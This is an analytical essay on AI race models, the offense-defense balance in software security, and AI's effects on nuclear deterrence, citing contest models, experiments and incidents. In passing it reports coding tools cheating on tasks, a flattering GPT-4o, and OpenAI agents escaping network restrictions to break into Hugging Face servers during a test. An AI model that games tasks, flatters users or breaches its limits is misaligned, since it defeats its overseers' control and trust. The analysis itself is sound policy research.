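Dafoe answered that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world. He said that competition does encourage safety where safety helps a company win, but that he was worried about cases where it does not. He added that competing for a prize wastes resources even if it harms no outsider, because each rival improves its own chances by reducing everyone else's. Harm to outsiders could make the loss much worse.

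A standard contest from economics shows what he had in mind. Suppose *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the others together spend *Y*, a rival that spends *x* can expect *V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. It keeps spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of extra chance, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If the rivals are all alike, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². For a prize of $100 million, the results in millions of dollars are:

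| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each can expect to keep | Each could expect if they drew lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 25 |

Two rivals use up half the value of the prize in competing for it, and four use up three quarters. All the contestants would have been better off drawing lots, though nobody outside the contest loses anything.

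Now suppose the effort put into competing comes out of safety. Each developer has staff time worth $40 million, all of which would go to safety if there were no race. When two developers compete, each has $15 million left for safety. When four compete, each has $21.25 million left, because a developer with a smaller chance of winning spends less on trying. Four developers therefore take more away from safety in total, but each is more careful than it would be against a single rival. In the 2013 model, by contrast, more teams usually make each team less careful. Whether extra competitors add to the danger depends on details like these, and on whether the danger comes from the average developer or the most careless one.

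The contest analogy has several limits. Safety budgets are not fixed, and investors who put money into a race may also pay for more safety work. Some of what companies spend on racing improves their products, so it is not all wasted. The analogy also leaves out the possibility of disaster, which would destroy the winner's own prize and so gives a developer some reason to be careful. Safety work may also help a developer win if it makes a system more reliable.

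Dafoe's reply also has a weakness. If "safety" means only the precautions that do not help a company win, then competition will reduce them more or less by definition. The importance of the argument depends on how much of safety consists of such precautions, which neither Dafoe nor the critic estimated.

Still, Dafoe seems right that competition can make developers neglect safety even without harm to outsiders. Stafford and colleagues' main results held when they modeled a disaster that hurts only the state that causes it. The critic has a stronger case about how bad things can get, since a company that bears all the damage from its own mistakes has much more reason to prevent them.

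Later models differ on whether the risk of a shared catastrophe slows a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it does not, because each racer would suffer the catastrophe no matter who built the dangerous system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The first model assumes that the winner takes everything, while the second allows the winner's advantage to be small. If a government expected that coming second would be tolerable, it would have less reason to race.

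In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a race between three AI companies. The companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power to put into research. Gan divides the extra risk between the contest for the prize and each company's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. The contest accounts for about 65% of the extra risk if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and about 44% if it carries a 25% chance.

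These figures suggest that Dafoe and the critic each described a large part of the problem, but they rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed already assumed. The shares also depend on which cause the calculation removes first, so Gan averaged the results from the two orders.

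### Evidence from an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzing the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

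The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the risk could reach 90% as when it could reach 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and that those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

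The second pattern resembles the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, but it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not in another. The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. The players were also not running companies, which have to consider customers, lawyers and their reputations.

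### Evidence from the companies

The most direct evidence about the companies themselves comes from Miles Brundage's chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, which argued that developers were already cutting corners. In 2023 they sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 their reports typically described outside testing that lasted a few days to a few weeks.

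He doubted that the innocent explanation, that companies had become better at testing, was complete. If it were, he reasoned, they should also have been fixing more of the known or easily found faults before release. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools sometimes cheated on the problems people gave them.

The leading AI companies had a similar gap in security. Experts at RAND thought these companies were years away from being able to keep out skilled government hackers, but the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker had reportedly broken into OpenAI in 2023.

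This evidence fits the race models, but it does not isolate competition as the cause. A company with no rivals might also release early for the revenue. Millions of users would still find faults that no test would have caught, and defending against a government's hackers is hard however much time a company has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes another pressure, the fear of bankruptcy. Many AI companies are startups that spend far more than they earn, and managers worried about going bankrupt may neglect unlikely disasters.

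Some insiders blamed commercial pressure. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, several prominent safety researchers, including members of an OpenAI team, left leading companies in 2024 and said that release schedules were taking priority over safety. They were in a good position to know, although people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

The companies' policies are perhaps more telling. Brundage pointed out that by mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies would be unlikely to include such a clause unless they expected pressure from a careless rival. The clauses are defensible, since a careful company that falls behind may leave careless ones to lead AI development. But if every leading developer has one, a single release without safeguards could lead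 all the others to relax theirs. The clauses show what the companies thought they might do in a race, but they are not evidence that any company has relaxed its safeguards for this reason.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, says that competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability and the value of reliable systems can encourage developers to make AI safer. In one of Brundage's own examples, OpenAI released a flattering model in a competitive market but then withdrew it. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections against theft and misuse while facing the same competition as other developers. States have also shown restraint. When Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022, the major military powers had not fielded fully autonomous robotic weapons, because they feared mistakes that would kill civilians or escalate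 a crisis.

Most of these cases involve faults that people would notice and blame on those responsible. Users can tell when a chatbot flatters them, and the press would report a robot shooting civilians. Weak defenses against a foreign intelligence agency are much harder for customers to see. Competition may therefore protect the kinds of safety that customers can judge and erode the rest, in which case the critic would be right about baby products and Dafoe would be right about catastrophes. A few examples cannot establish this, and the programming tools that cheat fit this explanation poorly, because companies released them even though programmers could see the fault.

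Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, agreeing to safety controls and audits. They were evidently willing to promise some safety measures while competing, but Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while slowing them all to a common pace lowers it to 4%.

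## Whether AI favors attack or defense

The race models include a prize for the winner but leave out what the winner could do to the loser. If AI makes attacking much easier than defending, a country has a lot to fear from coming second and a strong reason to hurry. If AI favors defense, a rival's lead of a few months matters less. IR scholars study this as the offense-defense balance, a concept they developed for armies crossing borders. Garfinkel and Dafoe had to revise it in 2019 before they could apply it to software and drones.

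### What the older measures left out

In 1995 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined the offense-defense balance as the ratio of attacker to defender investment that an attacker needs to win. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that this definition assumes the same ratio at every scale, so $3 billion must be just enough to defeat a defender who spends $1 billion.

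That can be wrong. Suppose a defender can afford to wall off only half its border. The attacker can walk around the end, so the wall is worth very little. If both sides double their budgets, the wall covers the whole border, and the attacker is worse off even though the ratio of their budgets has not changed. Something similar may have happened in 1940, when Germany went around the Maginot Line, the fortifications along part of France's eastern border. France had not extended the line along its border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, so doubling both sides' resources might well have helped the French.

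Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. It avoids the problem because the ratio can change as the defender's forces grow, although Glaser and Kaufmann did not draw attention to this. But both definitions still assume that an attack either succeeds or fails, and that the two sides' investments determine which. That assumption may be adequate for the conquest of a province, but it fits poorly with a campaign of cyberattacks on a power grid, where some attacks will probably work and nobody knows in advance how many.

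Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore started from a contest success function, the kind of formula that Trager and others later used for races. If the attacker invests *A*, the defender invests *D*, and *S* measures how well the attack goes, the attacker can expect

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*).

*S* can be the land an army captures, the number of missiles that hit a ship, or a yes-or-no outcome. *A* and *D* can be measured in dollars, in armored divisions, or in the welfare a country gives up to pay for them. Two measures of the balance follow from this function.

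Ratio-for-success starts from a level of success, *S\**, and asks how cheaply the attacker can reach it:

*D* / (the smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S\**).

A higher number means an easier attack, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. Success-from-a-ratio starts from the investments. If the defender invests *R\** times as much as the attacker, the attacker can expect

*F*(*D*/*R\**, *D*).

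When *R\** is 1, the two sides invest the same amount. Both measures depend on *D*, so they can change as both sides invest more, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call scaling. They leave out the advantage of striking first, which Glaser and Kaufmann had already argued is a separate matter.

### Why growth helps attackers first

In their model of an invasion, a border has multiple points where the attacker might break through. The defender does not know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker picks a few points and sends as many troops to each as can usefully fight there. To break through at a point, it needs a larger force than the defender has there.

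Suppose there are ten points, the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage, and at most one unit fits at any point. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit gets through by their formula. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, the amount falls back to 0.8. With five each, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker would need more than one unit at a point to beat it.

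The Normandy landings of 1944 had some of these features. The Allies deceived the Germans into guarding many beaches, then landed on five, with so many troops that Sword Beach became congested. If both sides had had far more soldiers, the Germans could have held every beach where they thought a landing was plausible.

The software model works the same way. A zero day is a flaw that the software's makers and users do not yet know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four. An attacker gains a zero day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds a random *A* of them while the defender finds a random *D*, the attacker can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero days.

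In a simplified example, a program has ten flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and an attack works if the attacker has found at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance of a successful attack is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected zero days | Chance that an attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
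| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |

When attackers and defenders are both bad at finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so as both improve, the attacker gets more gaps to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation." When both are very good, the defender has found nearly every flaw, which they call "defensive saturation." Their term for the shift from the first to the second is "offensive-then-defensive scaling."

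The second half of the pattern requires a very high *p*. In a program with 1,000 flaws, the attacker would still have about ten zero days at *p* = 0.99. But the illustration assumes that both sides are equally skilled, and the defender in the model is everyone who wants the flaws fixed. If together they find 90% of the ten flaws and a lone attacker finds 10%, the attacker has only about a 10% chance of finding a flaw they missed.

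Not every contest scales like this. The defender has to be able to stop an attack at any point it fully covers, and enough investment has to let it cover every point. At some lower level of investment the attacker has to be able to find gaps, and getting through somewhere has to count as success. Missile defense probably fails on coverage. If a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, the expected number of hits is

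*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*),

where *P* is the chance that an interceptor stops its target and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits. With one interceptor per missile, *P* = 0.8 and *Q* = 0.5, ten missiles score one hit and a hundred score ten. More missiles on both sides simply mean more hits. The ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors to change that, and interceptors fired so densely would get in each other's way. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so saturation is more plausible for them, though Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it "far from certain".

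Garfinkel and Dafoe expected scaling to matter more with AI, because software is easy to copy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a version for general readers, they borrowed Samuel Huntington's distinction between new kinds of force and additions to existing ones. The dreadnought battleship was a new kind of force, and few people could have predicted its effects. The race between Britain and Germany to build more dreadnoughts added to an existing force, which is easier to analyze. Tools that find software flaws are closer to an addition to an existing force. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already predicted that such tools would eventually find and fix every flaw in a program, and Garfinkel and Dafoe warned that attackers might benefit most before then.

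Garfinkel and Dafoe qualified the short-term forecast, saying that attackers could lose their early gains if defenders use similar tools. Both sides will then tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is no use to the attacker.

### Does the balance matter?

Offense-defense theory has had critics since long before AI. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) covers three of their main objections. First, nobody can measure the offense-defense ratio, so some scholars count casualties or captured territory instead. Second, weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because defenders also need mobility to reinforce weak points and attackers also need firepower to break through. Third, governments that want a war find ways to use whatever technology they have. Keir Lieber based this third argument on three cases: Prussia's wars of 1864 to 1871 and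 Germany's decisions in 1914 and 1939. He thinks leaders in these cases attacked to improve their country's position, not because technology pushed them into it.

Blagden accepts much of this but thinks it would be absurd to deny that the ease of attacking affects decisions to attack. In his view, political rivalry supplies the motive for war, and the balance between attack and defense affects only whether a government with a motive expects an attack to be worthwhile. He also insists that the balance depends on place. In 1940 the German army overran France but could not cross the English Channel.

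Garfinkel and Dafoe's version avoids most of these criticisms because its claims are narrower. They describe the balance for a particular kind of attack and particular opponents, and they decline to say what their results mean for the risk of war. The criticism about measurement does apply to them, though. Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so nobody can say whether defenders have found 10% of them or 90%, and the model supports opposite recommendations in the two cases.

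Offense may be even harder to tell from defense with AI than with tanks. A search for software flaws works the same way whether the aim is to fix them or to exploit them, and a government with a large bug-finding program cannot easily show its rivals that it will report what it finds. So even if AI favors defense in software, governments may still fear each other's programs.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe questioned the assumption, shared by most of the theory's supporters, that states are always worse off when attack gets easier. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. If they go to war, the loser disappears and the winner takes over its resources and, with no rival left, no longer needs an army.

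States do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, each state has to spend more to deter the other, and war becomes more likely. Spending on arms peaks when neither attacker nor defender has an edge, because extra forces then change the odds most. Beyond that point, who attacks matters more than who has the bigger army, so the states spend less and wars end sooner. The states' welfare is therefore U-shaped as offensive advantage grows, and lowest in the middle.

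The cost of staying armed strongly affects whether a state prefers to attack, because a gamble on war looks better when peace is expensive. To illustrate with their simplest formula, suppose the states are quarreling over something worth 20% of one state's yearly resources, the rival's territory is worth another 30%, and a war costs 20% every year from then on. Each state values next year at 90% of this year. A state that has to spend 20% of its resources on arms prefers attack to peace only when its chance of winning is above about 70%. If it has to spend 40%, that threshold falls to about 55%.

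Their examples include Japan, which spent more than a century divided among warlords who could not conquer and hold much territory. Around 1600, new weapons and better-organized armies let a few leaders unify the country, and a long peace followed. In China, the state of Qin ended more than two centuries of war with a nine-year campaign.

Bressler and colleagues caution that a strong defense is still best, that uniting by agreement is better than uniting by conquest, and that leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to be short. Applying the result to AI raises another problem. When offense has the advantage, welfare recovers largely because one state can absorb the other, but the model counts only what the states can expect to gain and leaves out how the winner treats the people it conquers. Dafoe's research agenda had listed lasting totalitarian rule among the worst things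 AI could lead to, and a technology that made conquest quick and easy could bring it about.

### What happened when AI began finding flaws

Software is the best place to test the scaling argument because AI has quickly increased the number of flaws that attackers and defenders can find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI had so far mostly accelerated or scaled up existing methods of attack, which is the kind of change Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled.

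Tests in 2025 slightly favored defenders. In a challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents played 23 matches in which each team attacked the other's machine while protecting its own. On average they patched 54% of flaws and broke in 28% of the time, but 12 of the matches were draws, and only 3 of the 11 wins came from capturing anything. In the DARPA challenge, though, an attacker with the same system would have known about the flaws that the system found but did not patch, which were at least 16% of the total.

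That gap became a practical problem in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Since then, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026), AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. By one count in KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the standard public catalog of flaws had gained 97,664 entries in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of what the firm was seeing to AI. Only 442 entries were credited to Anthropic, so many other people were searching too.

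VulnCheck found that the share of these flaws that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher as saying that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But because the total number of flaws doubled, the number exploited also doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,370. These figures cover only flaws that defenders already know about, so they leave out the attackers' private stock of zero days, which is what the model predicts.

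Attacks involving AI and previously unknown software flaws occasionally become public. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attacker the company had seen with a zero-day exploit it believed AI had developed. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, and Google may have stopped a large attack. Google based its belief on signs such as overly explanatory comments in the code and a made-up severity rating, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions during a test and break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

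### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

The software model assumes that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch, and every organization that uses the software has to install it. In the ten-flaw illustration with *p* = 0.99, the chance that an attack works rises from 9% to 68% if the defender fixes only nine of every ten flaws it finds.

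Fixing software flaws has become the hard part. Microsoft patched 974 flaws in September 2026, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. In November, several large organizations had outages, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which Hendrix and Faler took as a sign that rushed patches were breaking things. Halfway through the year, Cisco Talos (2026) found that 46% of the flaws on a government list of actively exploited flaws dated from 2025 or earlier. Many organizations had evidently left old flaws unpatched long after the usual patching period of one to three months.

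Publishing a patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had found an AI tool built to study patches and write exploits from them. Attackers may not always need the patch. Schneier had predicted that defenders would win in the long run, but in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) he described a programmer's finding that his AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public fix came out. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw quiet until a fix is ready, and that may no longer protect them.

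Patches also fail. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI systems both attack and repair the same software. In five programs whose flaws had no public solutions, repair scored higher in two and attack in three. On 209 flaws that were already public, the results depended on the model:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
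| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

Of the two OpenAI models, the one with the higher version number was much better at attacking but hardly better at repairing. This fits the idea that attackers gain first, although one pair of models is weak evidence, and the small lead for repair with GPT-5.3-Codex could be due to chance.

The follow-up tests fit the theory less well. In 92 of 524 cases where a defender had stopped the original attack, another attack still worked. Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled a single round of attack and defense. They guessed that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but said they had not studied this in depth. If attackers can keep getting around repairs, the defender has not covered a point just by finding the flaw there, and saturation may never occur.

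Speed matters for the same reason. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that appear, attract attackers and eventually get patched. In one of its models, the number of exploits stays limited only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than they patch them. AI speeds up all three. In the paper's numerical example, the number of exploits still grows without limit despite faster patching, because defenders don't find flaws quickly enough.

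The best sign of saturation so far comes from Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Linus Torvalds, its creator, wrote in November 2026 that fixes in one part of the system were reportedly coming in faster than new reports. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes him adding that "most other areas haven't reached that point yet". One reason is that people have limited time for review. A Linux developer gave up some of his reviewing that month because AI-written changes had grown to half of what he saw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a language model can produce a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, while an expert may need days to check it.

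The other obstacle is that new code can add new flaws, while the model assumes their number is fixed. The Linux version Torvalds was discussing had begun with the largest initial test release in the system's history, and AI coding assistants can also introduce flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to win decisively only if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added new ones.

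## Whether advanced AI would upset nuclear deterrence

The balance between attack and defense matters most where a single attack could decide a war. That is why nuclear powers use submarines and trucks to hide part of their second-strike force, the weapons they could still fire after a surprise attack.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned in 2019 that AI might expose retaliatory nuclear weapons and tempt even a defensive government to escalate first. In a 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe had said that satellites, underwater sensors and submersibles that trail submarines might together reveal most missile submarines and mobile launchers, and that hypersonic missiles would leave governments less time to decide whether to retaliate.

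The danger could grow long before anyone could disarm a rival completely. Suppose that in a crisis the side that attacks first suffers 60 units of damage from the other's surviving weapons, the side that waits too long suffers 100, and neither suffers any if both hold back. A government that wants only to limit its own losses should attack if it thinks the other side is more than 60% likely to do so. If better sensors reduce the damage from retaliation to 30 units, that threshold falls to 30%. Each side knows the other is making the same calculation, which makes an attack seem even more likely. Both would prefer peace, which makes this a stag hunt, and reassurance can help.

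### Fearon's case that deterrence will survive

Thirty years after his article on bargaining and war, James Fearon wrote in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons on world politics.

Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally, but nobody can safely invade North Korea now that it has nuclear weapons. Fearon compares the old kind of great-power war to wrestling, where size and strength matter most. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting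 more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. A country that used AGI to become far richer, or to build superb swarms of drones, could still be outbid in this way by a weaker nuclear power.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon stresses that thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned, and that nobody can test such an attack in advance. If the attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to work, it would have only about a 37% chance of success.

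That arithmetic is less decisive than it looks, because the attack would succeed 99.9% of the time if every step had an independent backup as reliable as the original. Fearon's case therefore also depends on failures that backups would share, such as a decoy that fools every sensor. The lack of testing hurts the attacker most here, because the attacker might discover a shared fault only during the attack. Fearon also relies on a book by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the signals from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys, and it has an easier task than the attacker because a few surviving weapons may be enough to deter.

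*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, lists three ways in which AI might threaten a second strike. Fearon suggests responses to each, and Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add some more drastic ones. Most of these responses have drawbacks:

| What AI might help an attacker do | How the other side could respond | Drawback |
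|---|---|---|
| Find and destroy the weapons | Add decoys, or keep submarines in large lakes at home | Expense, and perhaps an arms race |
| Disable the systems that transmit launch orders | Isolate them from other networks, let more people order a launch, or automate it | More risk of an accidental or rogue launch |
| Shoot down nearly every missile | Use weapons that change course unpredictably, or hide bombs in the attacker's country | Discovery of a hidden bomb could start a crisis |

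Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

Fearon accepts that such responses could be dangerous as well as costly. He doubts that many leaders would calmly plan a first strike, and thinks the greater risk is two governments fearing each other during a crisis. His argument is a good answer to people who expect AGI to let its owner rule the world, but it does not refute Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because deterrence could survive in his sense while a crisis became more likely to end in nuclear war.

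Fearon's case is weakest where the defender is slow or has few weapons. He points out that a new weapon design still has to pass through factories and military bureaucracies, which gives rivals time to adjust. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise says a rival would probably have time to notice and respond, unless a sudden breakthrough caught it unprepared. But factories and bureaucracies slow the rivals' response too, and a better way to analyze existing sensor data might need much less construction than a new class of submarine. North Korea, Fearon's best example of what a small arsenal can do, also has far fewer weapons to hide than the United States.

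Isolating command systems may help less than Fearon hopes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first got past network restrictions, although these are a much weaker barrier than complete physical separation. Fearon also admits that he is not sure what anyone could do if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear arsenal.

### Which danger is greater?

Fearon guesses that AGI would do more harm by spreading weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups. States have reasons not to use biological weapons, including fear of retaliation and the difficulty of keeping their own people healthy. If AGI let everyone design deadly pathogens, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. So far, a group that learned to make a biological agent has still had to produce and deliver it on a large scale. A pathogen that spreads by itself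 would remove much of that obstacle.

Fearon gives no numbers for this ranking, and it is less obvious than it sounds. Righetti estimated for GovAI that lone attackers would cause about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people would add as many expected deaths if AI raised its annual probability by little more than one in ten thousand. But Righetti considered a virus about as complex as influenza, and AGI might help people make something much worse. Fearon's stronger point, about policy, is that the United States and China both have reasons to keep such weapons away from terrorists, even if monitoring biology is harder than monitoring uranium.

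Nuclear weapons also protect only what a country would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with a monopoly on AGI could win many more proxy wars, and that the United States could lose much of its power abroad while its own territory stayed safe. Fearon agrees that early users of AGI might seize some territory, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He calls this "not nothing", but doesn't think it justifies panic or a preventive war.

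In his notes, he cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks superintelligent AI could find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons, as well as writers on AI-enabled coups and on sabotage. He does not cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe. A leading theorist of war is now arguing with people from the AI world, mostly using concepts his discipline already had. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for this kind of participation in 2019, but a commission and the claims of AI writers seem to have done more to prompt it than their article did.

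### Would faster progress be safer?

In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is or what it intends to do. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Analysts can count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and would prefer to shorten that period.

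She also hopes that governments could use AGI, once it arrived, to simulate how a blockade or economic sanctions might escalate. Rivals that adopted common methods could compare their forecasts. Many crises get worse because each side misreads the other, so even partial agreement about a move's consequences might help.

The problem with this argument is that it relies mostly on transparency. Kreps assumes that the main governments and companies can see one another's test results and the scale of their training. That visibility would make slow progress less ambiguous too, and without it, faster progress may leave them less time to find out what a rival has built. She acknowledges that a country that shares this information when others do not may put itself at a disadvantage.

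Kreps also concentrates on only one of the two causes of war that Fearon emphasized in 1995. Better information might reduce misjudgment, but rapid progress could shift power faster and so worsen the commitment problem. The race models are another reason for caution, because rivals that learn the race is close may cut back on safety. The Cold War is not clear evidence for moving fast either, since Brundage, in the same collection, attributes its later stability partly to the long time governments had to develop ideas and channels for diplomacy.

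Fearon's chapter also casts doubt on the forecasts. Wars between nuclear powers offer almost no data for testing predictions, so it would be hard to know whether AGI had improved the forecasts or made them more misleading. Two governments that shared a wrong forecast might still understand each other better, but they might also both conclude that a first strike would work. Kreps recognizes the danger of treating the output as neutral truth and wants militaries to test these systems and prepare for errors, which is sensible advice even for someone who rejects her case for speed.

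### Attacks on a rival's AI projects

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, asks in the same collection when the race might lead one country to attack another. His main concern is preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress before the rival becomes too strong. Leaders' beliefs matter most. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government that thinks otherwise might still attack. Van Evera reached a similar conclusion about the offense-defense balance.

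A country that wanted to slow a rival could go after data centers, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models themselves or the people who build them. It might use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. Mueller groups the ways to avert such attacks under three approaches, each with its own difficulty:

- **Protection.** A country can disperse, harden or duplicate its facilities, but this costs money and may slow its own research. An attacker can also look for whatever it left exposed.
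- **Retaliation.** The United States already has powerful armed forces, which should discourage a large attack. They are less use against sabotage that the attacker expects to hide or that seems too small to justify a war.
- **Reassurance.** A government can share technology or be more open about its plans, but its rivals may not believe promises of restraint while it is racing hard.

Some of these measures also work against each other. Building weapons for retaliation can look like preparing for an attack, which recreates the security dilemma. Mueller therefore favors steps that threaten nobody, such as getting better at identifying who carried out an attack.

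He does not think war is the likely outcome. Deterrence usually works, leaders tend to avoid wars they know are very risky, and China might prefer to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it. But he also mentions Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led its government into a disastrous war.

Mueller's argument depends on beliefs, so assessing it requires evidence about what governments currently think. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds little sign so far that either country expects a sudden strategic defeat. American officials think they are ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it. That is reassuring, though beliefs could change faster than armies or economies. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its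 military, but notes that companies looking for investors have the opposite incentive.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Others want to use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The sabotage could start with covert interference in the training of a model and escalate to attacks on data centers. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to try to build superintelligence alone.

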